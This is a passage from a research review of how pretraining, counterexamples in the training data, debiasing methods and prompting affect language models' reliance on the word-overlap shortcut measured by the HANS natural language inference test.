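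Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed a more general rule. A model's choice should depend on how easily it can extract the correct feature compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut. They measured ease of extraction with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL. For a shortcut *s* and a correct feature *t*,

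relative extractability of *t* = MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*)

They created 20 pairs of features for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In one pair, the correct feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was whether the noun before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of shortcut-only examples at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the correct feature was easier to extract, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the correct feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used the correct feature even if no training example contradicted the shortcut.

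Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes the preference. Their measure is also close to the outcome it predicts, because they estimated the MDL of the correct feature by training the whole model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, a distinction the final task also requires. The rule is still a plausible explanation of the HANS curve. All the models can easily detect shared words, and better pretraining may make semantic roles easier to extract, until MNLI's few counterexamples are enough for a model to learn to use them. Testing this would require measuring how extractable both features are for NLI in models from BERT-tiny to RoBERTa-large, because Lovering and colleagues studied only grammaticality.

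Bias towards easily extracted features also appears in other settings. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work on images in which networks usually relied more on whichever of two equally useful features was easier to decode before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends Lovering and colleagues' question to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples, and reports the same kind of bias.

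### The content of the pretraining text

More training text can weaken shortcuts and make grammar easier for a model to use, but it may also teach the model new shortcuts based on grammar. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that large language models learn to associate certain sentence structures with certain subject areas because the two often occur together in training data. The association persists after many rounds of further training and can cause errors.

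*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trains small models on text with either a natural word distribution, in which a few words are very common, or a uniform one, and adds 0.1% synthetic examples. At every checkpoint, it uses simple regressions to test how well frequency, position and value predict the model's answers when it compares two entities. A similar design for NLI could show when a model stops relying on word overlap, which comparing finished models like BERT and RoBERTa cannot show.

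A larger corpus might also contain the test itself. MNLI is old and widely copied, so a recent model could have seen its pairs during pretraining. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested for this by hiding one word in a test item and asking Qwen3.8-27B, a large language model, to restore it. On sentence-pair tests, the model recovered 43–70% of the words, but most of these appeared elsewhere in the same item and could be copied. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, recovery fell to 23–35%, and MNLI did not stand out from ANLI, a newer and harder NLI test. This gives no sign that the model had memorised MNLI in particular, though the check covers only one model and does not involve HANS.

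## What counterexamples in the training data contribute

Better pretraining, larger models and longer fine-tuning raised HANS accuracy with the same training data. Researchers have also kept the model fixed and changed the training data by removing counterexamples from MNLI, adding new ones, or reducing the influence of examples that support the overlap shortcut.

### Removing the pairs with the highest overlap

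*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* argues that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data. On this account, they do better on HANS because they learn more than other models do from the few counterexamples in MNLI. A pretrained model that never sees those examples should then lose its advantage. The study tested this as follows:

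1. For every neutral and contradiction pair in the MNLI training set, calculate the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.
2. Sort these pairs from the highest overlap to the lowest.
3. Delete pairs from the top of the list, in increasing amounts, and fine-tune models on what remains.
4. For comparison, delete the same number of training pairs at random and fine-tune again.
5. Test all the models on HANS.

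Every model's HANS accuracy fell as more high-overlap pairs were removed from the training data, but removing examples at random did not change it. With "6.4% counterexamples removed", most pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest.

The paper is inconsistent about what the 6.4% is a percentage of. The text suggests a share of the counterexamples, but 6.4% of the 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap is only 47 pairs, too few to explain such a collapse. The figure caption refers to a fraction of the training data, which would be about 25,000 pairs. A share of all non-entailment pairs would be about 17,000. The caption's meaning is the most likely, but whether the count was 17,000 or 25,000, the researchers deleted more than 20 times as many pairs as have complete overlap.

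The collapse therefore does not show that the 727 pairs alone raise BERT's accuracy above chance. Most of the deleted pairs had at least one hypothesis word missing from the premise, and Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT treats such pairs very differently from those with complete overlap. Pairs with a missing word may still teach a model that shared words are not enough for entailment.

Deleting the counterexamples both removes examples of how word order or grammar can block an entailment and makes the shortcut correct on every complete-overlap pair in the training data, instead of about nine in ten. An experiment could separate these effects by also deleting matching numbers of entailment pairs to keep the shortcut's reliability steady.

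### Why PAWS needs more counterexamples

Pretraining helps much less on PAWS, the paraphrase test with high word overlap. Models for this task usually train on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has about 364,000 question pairs. When two QQP questions contain the same words, they nearly always mean the same thing, as with "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". PAWS includes pairs in which swapping words changes the meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?".

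After training on QQP, BERT-base scored 40.6% on PAWS without pretraining and 36.1% with it. RoBERTa-base scored highest, at 42.6%. Most PAWS pairs are not paraphrases, so these figures depend heavily on response bias, but they show no rise comparable to the one on HANS.

One possible reason is that QQP has fewer counterexamples, with only 247 non-paraphrase pairs that contain exactly the same words. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* proposes that models also learn less from each counterexample, because PAWS is harder to learn. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on up to 11,990 examples from each test and evaluated them on held-out examples. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only about 90% with the full set.

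PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have taller parse trees. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base did worse on the longer and more complex PAWS pairs. However, the HANS training and test examples in this comparison come from the same 30 templates, so a model can reach 100% by learning the templates. The experiment is good evidence that PAWS is hard, but weaker evidence of how many natural counterexamples a model would need to do well on HANS.

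### Training on several datasets at once

In the same study, the researchers tried to make better use of the existing counterexamples through multi-task training, in which one model learns from several datasets together. The datasets share the pretrained network, and each has its own output layer. For NLI, the researchers combined MNLI with SNLI, QQP and 60,000 PAWS pairs.

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
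|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | MNLI only | 84.5% | 62.5% | 75.8% | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| BERT-base | Multi-task | 83.7% | 68.2% | 89.5% | 61.9% | 53.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | MNLI only | 87.4% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | Multi-task | 86.4% | 72.8% | 90.3% | 64.8% | 63.5% |

BERT-base gained 5.7 points on HANS, but neither RoBERTa-base nor RoBERTa-large improved. The evidence for BERT's gain is weaker than the paper's significance test implies. The paper gives the standard deviation of BERT-base's 62.5% accuracy as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. The 3.4 figure is much more plausible, because accuracy on two of the three parts varied by almost 5 points. With that figure, the gain is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

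Almost all of that gain came on lexical overlap, the most common kind of counterexample in MNLI. This fits the idea that multi-task training helps a model learn from counterexamples it already has. RoBERTa-base's advantage over BERT-base fits that idea less well. The paper describes it as mainly a gain on lexical overlap, but it is 12.7 points there, 10.9 on constituents and 11.2 on subsequences. Better pretraining thus helped nearly as much on constituents and subsequences, where counterexamples are very scarce.

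The study's cleanest removal test used paraphrase data, where the exact number of removed pairs is known. Multi-task training with QQP as the main task raised BERT-base's PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. When the researchers deleted 228 non-paraphrase pairs with complete word overlap from QQP, about 0.06% of the dataset, PAWS accuracy fell to 38.2%. Deleting 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. QQP accuracy was 91.3% in all three cases.

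Deleting the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, here an auxiliary dataset, had about the same effect on PAWS as deleting 727 random MNLI pairs. Nearly all the benefit of the auxiliary datasets therefore depended on a few hundred examples in the main dataset. This supports the study's explanation for paraphrases, but the researchers tested deleting exactly those 727 pairs on PAWS, not on HANS.

### Adding counterexamples

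McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the same templates as HANS to MNLI, enlarging the training set by about 8%. Their models then did very well on HANS, except for the Decomposable Attention model (DA) on sentences where word order matters. The added data included a thousand examples of every test template, so a high score may only show that a model has learned the templates. The improvement partly transferred to another set of word-overlap problems, but only for sentences about as long as those in HANS.

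Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples and took them from MNLI. They tested the earlier suggestion that BERT has the grammatical information but does not use it. If that is right, a few examples of one construction should also improve accuracy on others, whereas otherwise BERT would have to learn each construction separately, from many examples.

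The best method in "Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" uses an MNLI hypothesis as the premise and swaps its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and the pair is labeled neutral. The conversion is automatic, so some sentences sound odd and some labels are wrong. "The buyer met the seller" normally implies "The seller met the buyer", but that pair would also be labeled neutral.

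Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 counterexamples to the training data and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set. With 1,215, accuracy on the non-entailment lexical overlap cases in HANS rose from 28% to 73%, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Accuracy also improved on several constructions that the added examples did not contain.

| Non-entailment cases | Example | MNLI only | With swapped pairs added |
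|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor saw the lawyer. → The lawyer saw the doctor. | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 33% | 83% |
| Clause after a verb such as "heard" | The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 2% | 50% |
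| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 1% | 13% |

Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects reached 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405. Those 405 pairs equal only 0.1% of MNLI's size and increase the number of complete-overlap counterexamples by about half. The kind of counterexample evidently matters as well as the number, since BERT scored 19% after training on MNLI alone, which already contains 727.

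Min and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly had the grammatical information and only needed a signal to use it, except perhaps for passives. As a control, they scrambled the words of both sentences in each added pair and assigned labels at random. HANS accuracy did not improve, which supports the view that the added pairs must convey something about grammar.

A cruder rule, answering non-entailment whenever the hypothesis reorders the premise's words, could also explain much of this pattern. The order changes in the examples with swaps, prepositional phrases and relative clauses, so a model using this rule would improve on them. It would still fail on the passive example, where the order stays the same. The rule does not explain the jump from 2% to 50% after verbs such as "heard", because the order is unchanged there too. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether the model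 also starts to reject correct passives, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors".

Accuracy on the entailment half fell. Min and colleagues report that their best model did about equally well on the entailment and non-entailment halves of the lexical overlap cases. If that means about 73% on each, its accuracy on the entailment cases dropped by at least 20 points, since all 100 unaugmented runs had scored 93% or more on them. In that case, overall accuracy on lexical overlap rose by roughly 10 points rather than 45, and part of the 45-point gain reflects a change in response bias.

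Researchers can also raise the share of useful examples by selecting from existing data. Bhargava and colleagues had mixed results when they trained on subsets of hard MNLI examples. A pair can be hard because its label is ambiguous or its vocabulary is rare, so a set of hard examples may not contain many counterexamples.

### Product of experts

Debiasing methods leave the examples as they are and change how much each one influences the model. In a common method, product of experts, researchers first train a weak model on features connected with the shortcut, such as the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. They then train the main model in combination with the weak one. For each label *i*,

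combined probability of *i* = main(*i*) · weak(*i*) / Σₖ main(*k*) · weak(*k*)

Training improves the combined probability of the correct label but adjusts only the main model, which later answers on its own.

Suppose ten training pairs have complete overlap, nine labelled entailment and one neutral, which is roughly the ratio in MNLI. The weak model cannot tell them apart, so it gives each pair a probability of 0.90 for entailment and 0.05 for each other label. The main model has not learned anything yet and gives every label a probability of one third, so the combined probabilities are the same as the weak model's.

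With the usual cross-entropy loss, each training pair pushes the main model's entailment score up in proportion to 1 − *p* if its label is entailment and down in proportion to *p* otherwise. Here *p* is the predicted probability of entailment, which comes from the main model alone in ordinary fine-tuning and from the main and biased models combined in product of experts.

| Training method | *p* | Push from each entailment pair | Push from the neutral pair | Total over ten pairs |
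|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 | +5.7 |
| Product of experts | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |

Suppose ten training pairs have matching words, nine labelled entailment and one neutral. In ordinary fine-tuning, they together teach the main model to answer entailment when the words match. In product of experts, the nine entailment pairs' combined effect on the main model cancels the neutral pair's, so the model gains nothing from overlap alone. It can still improve by finding what distinguishes the neutral pair from the other nine, such as its word order.

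The method increases the influence of counterexamples, but it still needs them in the training data. If all ten pairs were labeled entailment, the weak model would be almost certain of the answer, so the main model would learn hardly anything from them.

Training with a weak model can also lower accuracy on ordinary pairs, because the main model learns less from those the weak model gets right. *Mind the Trade-off* reports that product of experts lowered BERT-base's accuracy on the matched MNLI development set from 84.3% to 83.5% when the weak model was given only the hypothesis. A more flexible version, learned-mixin, lowered it to 80.5%.

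To avoid this loss, *Mind the Trade-off* proposes confidence regularisation. An ordinary fine-tuned model, the teacher, first gives probabilities *t*ᵢ for every training pair. If the weak model assigns probability *b* to the correct label, the main model learns to reproduce the softened probabilities

*t*ᵢ^(1−*b*) / Σₖ *t*ₖ^(1−*b*)

With teacher probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and *b* = 0.9, the targets become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The main model still learns to choose entailment, but with low confidence. When *b* is close to 0, as it is for a counterexample, the teacher's probabilities hardly change.

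On HANS, BERT-base scored 61.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.2% with product of experts and 69.1% with confidence regularisation. Confidence regularisation kept MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. Product of experts raised accuracy by about 12 points on both subsequences and constituents, and its overall score implies almost no change on lexical overlap. Multi-task training had improved BERT mainly on lexical overlap, so methods with similar overall gains can improve different parts of the test.

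### Debiasing results from 2026

*UNMASK* builds its weak model from shortcuts that a language model proposes and statistical tests confirm. The fullest version of its product-of-experts method also gives extra weight to rare combinations of shortcut and label. The table gives averages over three seeds, with the standard deviation for lexical overlap.

| Model | Training | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | Overall HANS |
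|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| BERT-base | Product of experts | 54.3% ± 18.9 | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| BERT-base | With extra weighting | 55.5% ± 18.5 | 19.3% | 34.7% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | Ordinary | 80.5% ± 5.5 | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | Product of experts | 88.4% ± 2.9 | 36.4% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | With extra weighting | 90.2% ± 3.4 | 39.8% | 55.2% | 78.6% |

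BERT's accuracy on lexical overlap rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with three seeds and a standard deviation of 18.9 points, the average could easily be off by 10 points or more. Accuracy on the entailment half stayed above 97%, so BERT got better at telling entailment from non-entailment. At least part of the gain from swapped pairs did not come from this kind of improvement.

The low starting point makes the rise look larger. BERT's ordinary fine-tuning used 1,024 examples per update for at most five epochs, or about 1,900 updates. The learning rate was scheduled to rise for 2,000 updates, so training ended before the rate reached its peak.

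Accuracy on the non-entailment half is not enough to judge debiasing. *UNMASK* also tests LEACE, which erases the directions in a model's internal representations that correspond to known shortcuts. LEACE raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on non-entailment lexical overlap examples to 94.9%, the highest in the comparison, but overall HANS accuracy fell from 74.5% to 71.6%.

Removing one shortcut can also make a model less accurate until others are removed too. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains this with a simple linear model in which the true signal and each shortcut add to or subtract from the score for the correct label. Suppose the true signal has strength 1.0, shortcut A has 0.8 and shortcut B has 1.5. For an input where A supports the correct label and B opposes it, the total is 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the answer is correct. Without A, the total is −0.5 and the answer is wrong. Without either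 shortcut, the total is 1.0 and the answer is correct.

In this model, accuracy on the worst-affected group of inputs never falls as training removes more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups can. In experiments on images with four artificial shortcuts, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes were in the predicted direction. The temporary drop in the paper's HANS results has the same shape, but at 2.4 points it is about as large as the usual variation between seeds for BERT-base, so it may be due to chance.

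The best HANS result in *Peel, Don't Whack* was 64.7%, from a model trained on all 12 kinds of automatically rewritten sentences. Versions that used only rewrites chosen by their effect on the model scored 62.4% and 62.8%. A search for shortcuts among the model's own mistakes confirmed only features of writing style, and not the overlap shortcut, which is the best known one in MNLI.

### Pretraining against counterexamples

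Pretraining and counterexamples in the training data each affect HANS accuracy when the other stays fixed. Pretraining added 12.6 points to BERT-base's accuracy with no change to MNLI. When researchers kept the pretrained model the same, deleting counterexamples lowered accuracy and adding them raised it.

Pretraining and MNLI's own counterexamples also seem to depend on each other. After the counterexamples were deleted, most models got almost no benefit from pretraining, and the counterexamples did not help models that had not been pretrained.

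The way HANS is scored weakens this evidence for an interaction. Without the high-overlap non-entailment pairs, training rewards a model for answering entailment whenever the words match. Its overall accuracy will then be close to 50%, even if it still gives slightly higher entailment probabilities to the pairs that are truly entailment. This happened with RoBERTa-base after one epoch. AUC scores for the models in the removal experiment would show whether pretraining had stopped helping them distinguish entailment from non-entailment or had only stopped affecting their answers.

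Pretraining is not strictly necessary either. ESIM and SPINN, which have no pretraining like BERT's, learned to do well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to the training data. BERT needed only 405 added examples to master one construction and improve on several others. The two experiments used different sentences, so these counts can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that pretraining mainly reduces how many counterexamples a model needs.

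With enough pretraining, a model might need no counterexamples. RoBERTa-base needed almost none in Warstadt and colleagues' artificial tasks, and models in Lovering and colleagues' tasks needed none when the correct feature was easier to extract than the shortcut. The claim that pretrained models do not extrapolate is therefore well supported for BERT on MNLI but too strong as a general rule. RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose slightly after the deletion, which may be an early sign of the same effect.

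## Large language models, prompted and fine-tuned

Every model on the main curve learned the task from MNLI, but large language models can attempt NLI without this training. The prompt gives the model the premise, the hypothesis and a question such as "True or False?", and the model's answer is whichever of the two words it gives the higher probability. The prompt may also contain a few solved examples, called shots. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so any shortcut the model follows must come from pretraining or the prompt.

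### HANS examples in the prompt

Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, comparing MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | No examples | One example | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
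| MT-NLG | 51.6% | 60.0% | 73.2% |

GPT-2 stayed near chance however many examples it received. MT-NLG was also near chance without examples, partly because it strongly favoured one of the two answers. On average, it gave 30% of its probability to words other than "True" and "False". With two examples, it gave almost all its probability to those two words.

Comparing two models that differ in size by a factor of 350 can't show how accuracy changes between those sizes. Smith and colleagues tested several checkpoints from MT-NLG's pretraining, which is more informative because model size stays the same. HANS accuracy rose with the amount of text the model had processed. Most checkpoints did best with two examples in the prompt, and only the most fully trained one, at 270 billion tokens, benefited from more.

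The prompts also gave MT-NLG counterexamples, which models trained on MNLI rarely see. The examples came from a HANS training set of 30,000 pairs built from the same templates as the test, so every non-entailment example in the prompt was a counterexample. Smith and colleagues excluded examples from the template under test, but a prompt for a non-entailed passive could still contain an entailed passive. When they lifted the exclusion, accuracy rose substantially with more examples. They conclude that prompting, like fine-tuning, works best when the examples match the test. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* also draws its HANS examples for GPT-4o from the dataset's own training set. Five-shot scores from such prompts are weak evidence of how a model would perform with ordinary NLI examples.

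Smith and colleagues reported MT-NLG's accuracy on each of the 30 templates, with 32 examples in the prompt and the model's probabilities shifted to correct for its bias toward one answer. The averages below come from those scores, with the range across five templates in brackets.

| Part of HANS | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Overall | Pairs called entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% (46–75%) | 98% (95–99%) | 81% | 33% |
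| Subsequence | 84% (55–98%) | 61% (26–80%) | 72% | 62% |
| Constituent | 76% (55–93%) | 70% (56–81%) | 73% | 53% |

MT-NLG's errors look very different from those of fine-tuned BERT, which answered entailment for about nine in ten pairs or more in each part. MT-NLG answered entailment for only a third of the lexical overlap pairs. In that part, it was right on less than half of the entailed conjunctions, such as "The secretary and the lawyers called the president" paired with "The secretary called the president". This surprised the researchers.

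MT-NLG also did well on passives, scoring 94.7% on non-entailed pairs, which BERT-base almost never got right, and 74.6% on entailed ones. The hypothesis reverses the order of the two nouns in the entailed pairs and keeps it in the non-entailed pairs. A model that rejected every reordered hypothesis and accepted the rest would get both kinds wrong. MT-NLG's answers must depend on the passive construction, although related examples in the prompt may have helped.

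The model still answered "entailment" more often when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise. Smith and colleagues take this to suggest that the model partly relies on surface similarity. If so, it probably learned to do this in pretraining, since complete overlap does not predict the label among HANS examples.

### Which part of the gain is response bias

MT-NLG scored 70.2% with two examples in the prompt. Using only entailment examples raised accuracy to 73%. Adding more examples and shifting the decision threshold raised it to 78.6%, Smith and colleagues' best result.

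The increase to 73% came from a deliberately one-sided prompt with two entailment examples. Smith and colleagues found that the more non-entailment examples a prompt contains, the more often the model answers non-entailment. Entailment examples push its answers the other way. Because this prompt improved accuracy, the model had probably been answering non-entailment too often. Fine-tuned BERT has the opposite bias, toward entailment.

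A correction of response bias could explain the whole rise from 70.2% to 78.6%. Under the formulas for discrimination and response bias, an accuracy of 78.6% requires a *d*′ of at least 2 · Φ⁻¹(0.786), or about 1.59. With the same *d*′ and a badly placed threshold, the model would get about 45% of one half right and 96% of the other, which averages 70%. However, the number of examples also changed, which may account for some or all of the rise, and Smith and colleagues do not give the accuracy on each half before the correction.

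As with the rising part of the main curve, a shift in threshold cannot explain the first 20 points above chance, since even 70.2% accuracy requires a *d*′ of at least 1.06. The corrected scores in the table average 74.6% on the entailment half and 76.2% on the non-entailment half, so little response bias remains overall. MT-NLG could tell the halves apart, but its uncorrected accuracy understated how well.

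The correction is easier on HANS than on an unbalanced dataset. Half of the HANS pairs are entailment and half are non-entailment, so a threshold that gives each answer about half the time is close to the best one. On a dataset with few non-entailment pairs, the same threshold would change many correct entailment answers to non-entailment.

### RTE and MNLI examples in the prompt

A closer equivalent of the main curve comes from putting ordinary NLI examples in the prompt and using HANS only for testing. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* with seven sizes of OPT, a family of text-generating models pretrained on the same data. They took 16 examples, split equally between the labels, from either MNLI without its neutral pairs or RTE, an older dataset with two labels. They either put the examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the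 model on them for 40 epochs. They used only the lexical overlap part of HANS.

The table gives results for RTE, where always choosing the more common label scores 52.7%. Mosbach and colleagues published averages for the prompted 30-billion-parameter model and the differences between models. The other scores are calculated from these figures and are accurate to about one percentage point.

| OPT parameters | Prompted: RTE | Prompted: HANS | Fine-tuned: RTE | Fine-tuned: HANS |
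|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 53% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| 350 million | 53% | 50% | 58% | 51% |
| 1.3 billion | 53% | 50% | 61% | 52% |
| 2.7 billion | 56% | 50% | 64% | 53% |
| 6.7 billion | 62% | 50% | 63% | 62% |
| 13 billion | 62% | 54% | 63% | 64% |
| 30 billion | 62% | 61% | 63% | 59% |

With both prompting and fine-tuning, HANS accuracy stays flat and then rises as model size increases. Prompted models gain about 11 points on HANS between 6.7 and 30 billion parameters, but nothing on RTE. In fine-tuned models, the rise occurs at smaller sizes, between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, again with no corresponding change in RTE accuracy. The pattern therefore appears even without MNLI training, at least in this model family, although the rise begins at much larger sizes than with full fine-tuning on MNLI.

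Learning from counterexamples can hardly explain the rise. Even if all 727 of MNLI's counterexamples were contradictions, fewer than 1 in 20 sets of 16 examples would contain any. The larger OPT models must therefore owe most of their advantage to pretraining. They also have little opportunity to learn the overlap shortcut from so few examples, since complete overlap is rare among entailment pairs too.

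A prompted model's accuracy on HANS varies widely with the choice of examples in the prompt, much as BERT's varies with the random seed. The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% over different sets of MNLI examples but reached 72.3% with the best set, and only four of ten sets gave good results.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning outperforms prompting for their largest model, but this result depends on how they choose the checkpoint. If they choose by in-distribution accuracy, fine-tuning is 2 points worse than prompting on HANS with RTE and equal with MNLI. If they choose by HANS accuracy, fine-tuning is 6 points better with RTE and 10 points better with MNLI. At 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning is better under either rule. They also found that 50 random HANS pairs were enough to identify a good checkpoint, so a small out-of-distribution sample can provide information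 that in-distribution accuracy does not.

Mosbach and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 77.6% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS. They describe GPT-3 as prompted and much more robust than fine-tuned RoBERTa. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) describes that earlier work as fine-tuning both models on MNLI and finding similar performance on HANS. The accounts may differ partly because they make different comparisons, since RoBERTa-large has similar HANS accuracy to GPT-3 but falls much further below its own MNLI accuracy. But the accounts also differ on whether GPT-3 was trained on MNLI at all, so its 75.3% is weak evidence about prompting.

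### What fine-tuning does to stronger models

Fine-tuning a model that already does well when prompted can lower its accuracy on other datasets. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial models on 10,000 pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and averaged each result over five seeds.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Change in points |
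|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | 85.0% | 92.5% | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Challenging sets | 64.8% | 59.6% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Other sets | 83.0% | 79.6% | −3.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | SNLI | 82.4% | 92.6% | +10.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Challenging sets | 76.9% | 65.9% | −11.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Other sets | 79.2% | 81.4% | +2.2 |

The six challenging sets are the three rounds of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), WANLI, the implied-entailment part of the INLI dataset, and COPA-NLI, which the researchers built from an earlier reasoning test. They do not include HANS, and none of them isolates complete word overlap. The losses show that fine-tuning on SNLI can reduce performance on unfamiliar inference problems, but they do not show that the models adopted the overlap shortcut.

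Stacey and colleagues' grouping of the test sets may exaggerate the loss for GPT-4o-mini. They called a set challenging if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which favours sets where fine-tuning lowered that model's accuracy most. Gemini's larger loss is better evidence, because its scores were not used to group the sets.

Even after these losses, the commercial models did better than older encoders. DeBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI, averaged 48.4% on the challenging sets, compared with 65.9% for Gemini. The gain in robustness was not uniform, since the gap on WANLI was only one point and most of Gemini's lead came from the other five sets.

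*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* uses HANS to test whether training on examples written by another model makes a model rely more on the overlap shortcut. One copy of Llama-2-7B was trained to write MNLI-like pairs and generated about 1.8 million of them. Other copies were fine-tuned on between zero and 391,722 MNLI pairs, then on up to 73,080 of the generated pairs.

Complete overlap was more common in the synthetic data than in MNLI, but only slightly more predictive of entailment. Among pairs with complete overlap, 92% were entailment in the synthetic data and 90% in MNLI. HANS accuracy declined while MNLI accuracy rose in the model that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs, but not in models with other starting points. Adding original MNLI data usually raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding the same amount of synthetic data.

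As a check, the researchers selected synthetic data in which every entailment pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailment lexical overlap examples then dropped towards zero. A pretrained model with seven billion parameters can still rely almost completely on overlap if overlap predicts the labels in its fine-tuning data strongly enough.

### HANS and related results from 2026

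No published HANS score was found for a leading model of 2026. The newest available result is for a smaller, older model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, published in September 2026, reports that it scores 70.6% under a method the paper labels "Prompt", with 98.9% on the entailment half and 42.3% on the non-entailment half.

The model may have been trained on the task despite the label. The same row contains scores of 91.7% and 92.4%, apparently for MNLI. The best prompted model in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reached 89.3%, so the method probably includes fine-tuning. If so, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than Bhargava and colleagues' RoBERTa-large on MNLI but about nine points lower on HANS, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters.

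Much of Llama's error comes from response bias. Like BERT, it answers "entailment" too readily when the premise and hypothesis share words, but it is far better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed examples. Its scores on these two halves of HANS give a *d*′ of about 2.1, enough for 85% accuracy with an unbiased threshold.

Response bias also affects some of the newer models in "Shortcuts or Memorisation?", which tests eight large language models on damaged versions of MNLI and other datasets. After the researchers deleted every noun, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 87% of MNLI pairs, compared with 52% of intact pairs. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% when the researchers subtracted each answer's average score before choosing the highest.

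The study also shuffled the words within each sentence, which leaves word overlap unchanged but destroys the information about who did what to whom that many HANS questions require. Four open-weight models kept between 32% and 52% of their above-chance MNLI performance. High accuracy on MNLI is thus possible with little use of word order, but the result does not show that the models ignore word order when it is intact.

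In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that shared words affect the internal representations of recent models. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models designed to represent the meaning of text. Each item had an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shared many words with the original but meant something else. A representation passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

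Failures occurred throughout the models' layers but were less common in the later ones. The two models trained to represent meaning were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a named entity, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute or a relation, for example by swapping the subject and object. Such swaps resemble those in HANS, but the distance between representations doesn't determine how a model will answer an NLI question, because a model may represent two sentences as similar and still use the remaining difference to answer correctly.

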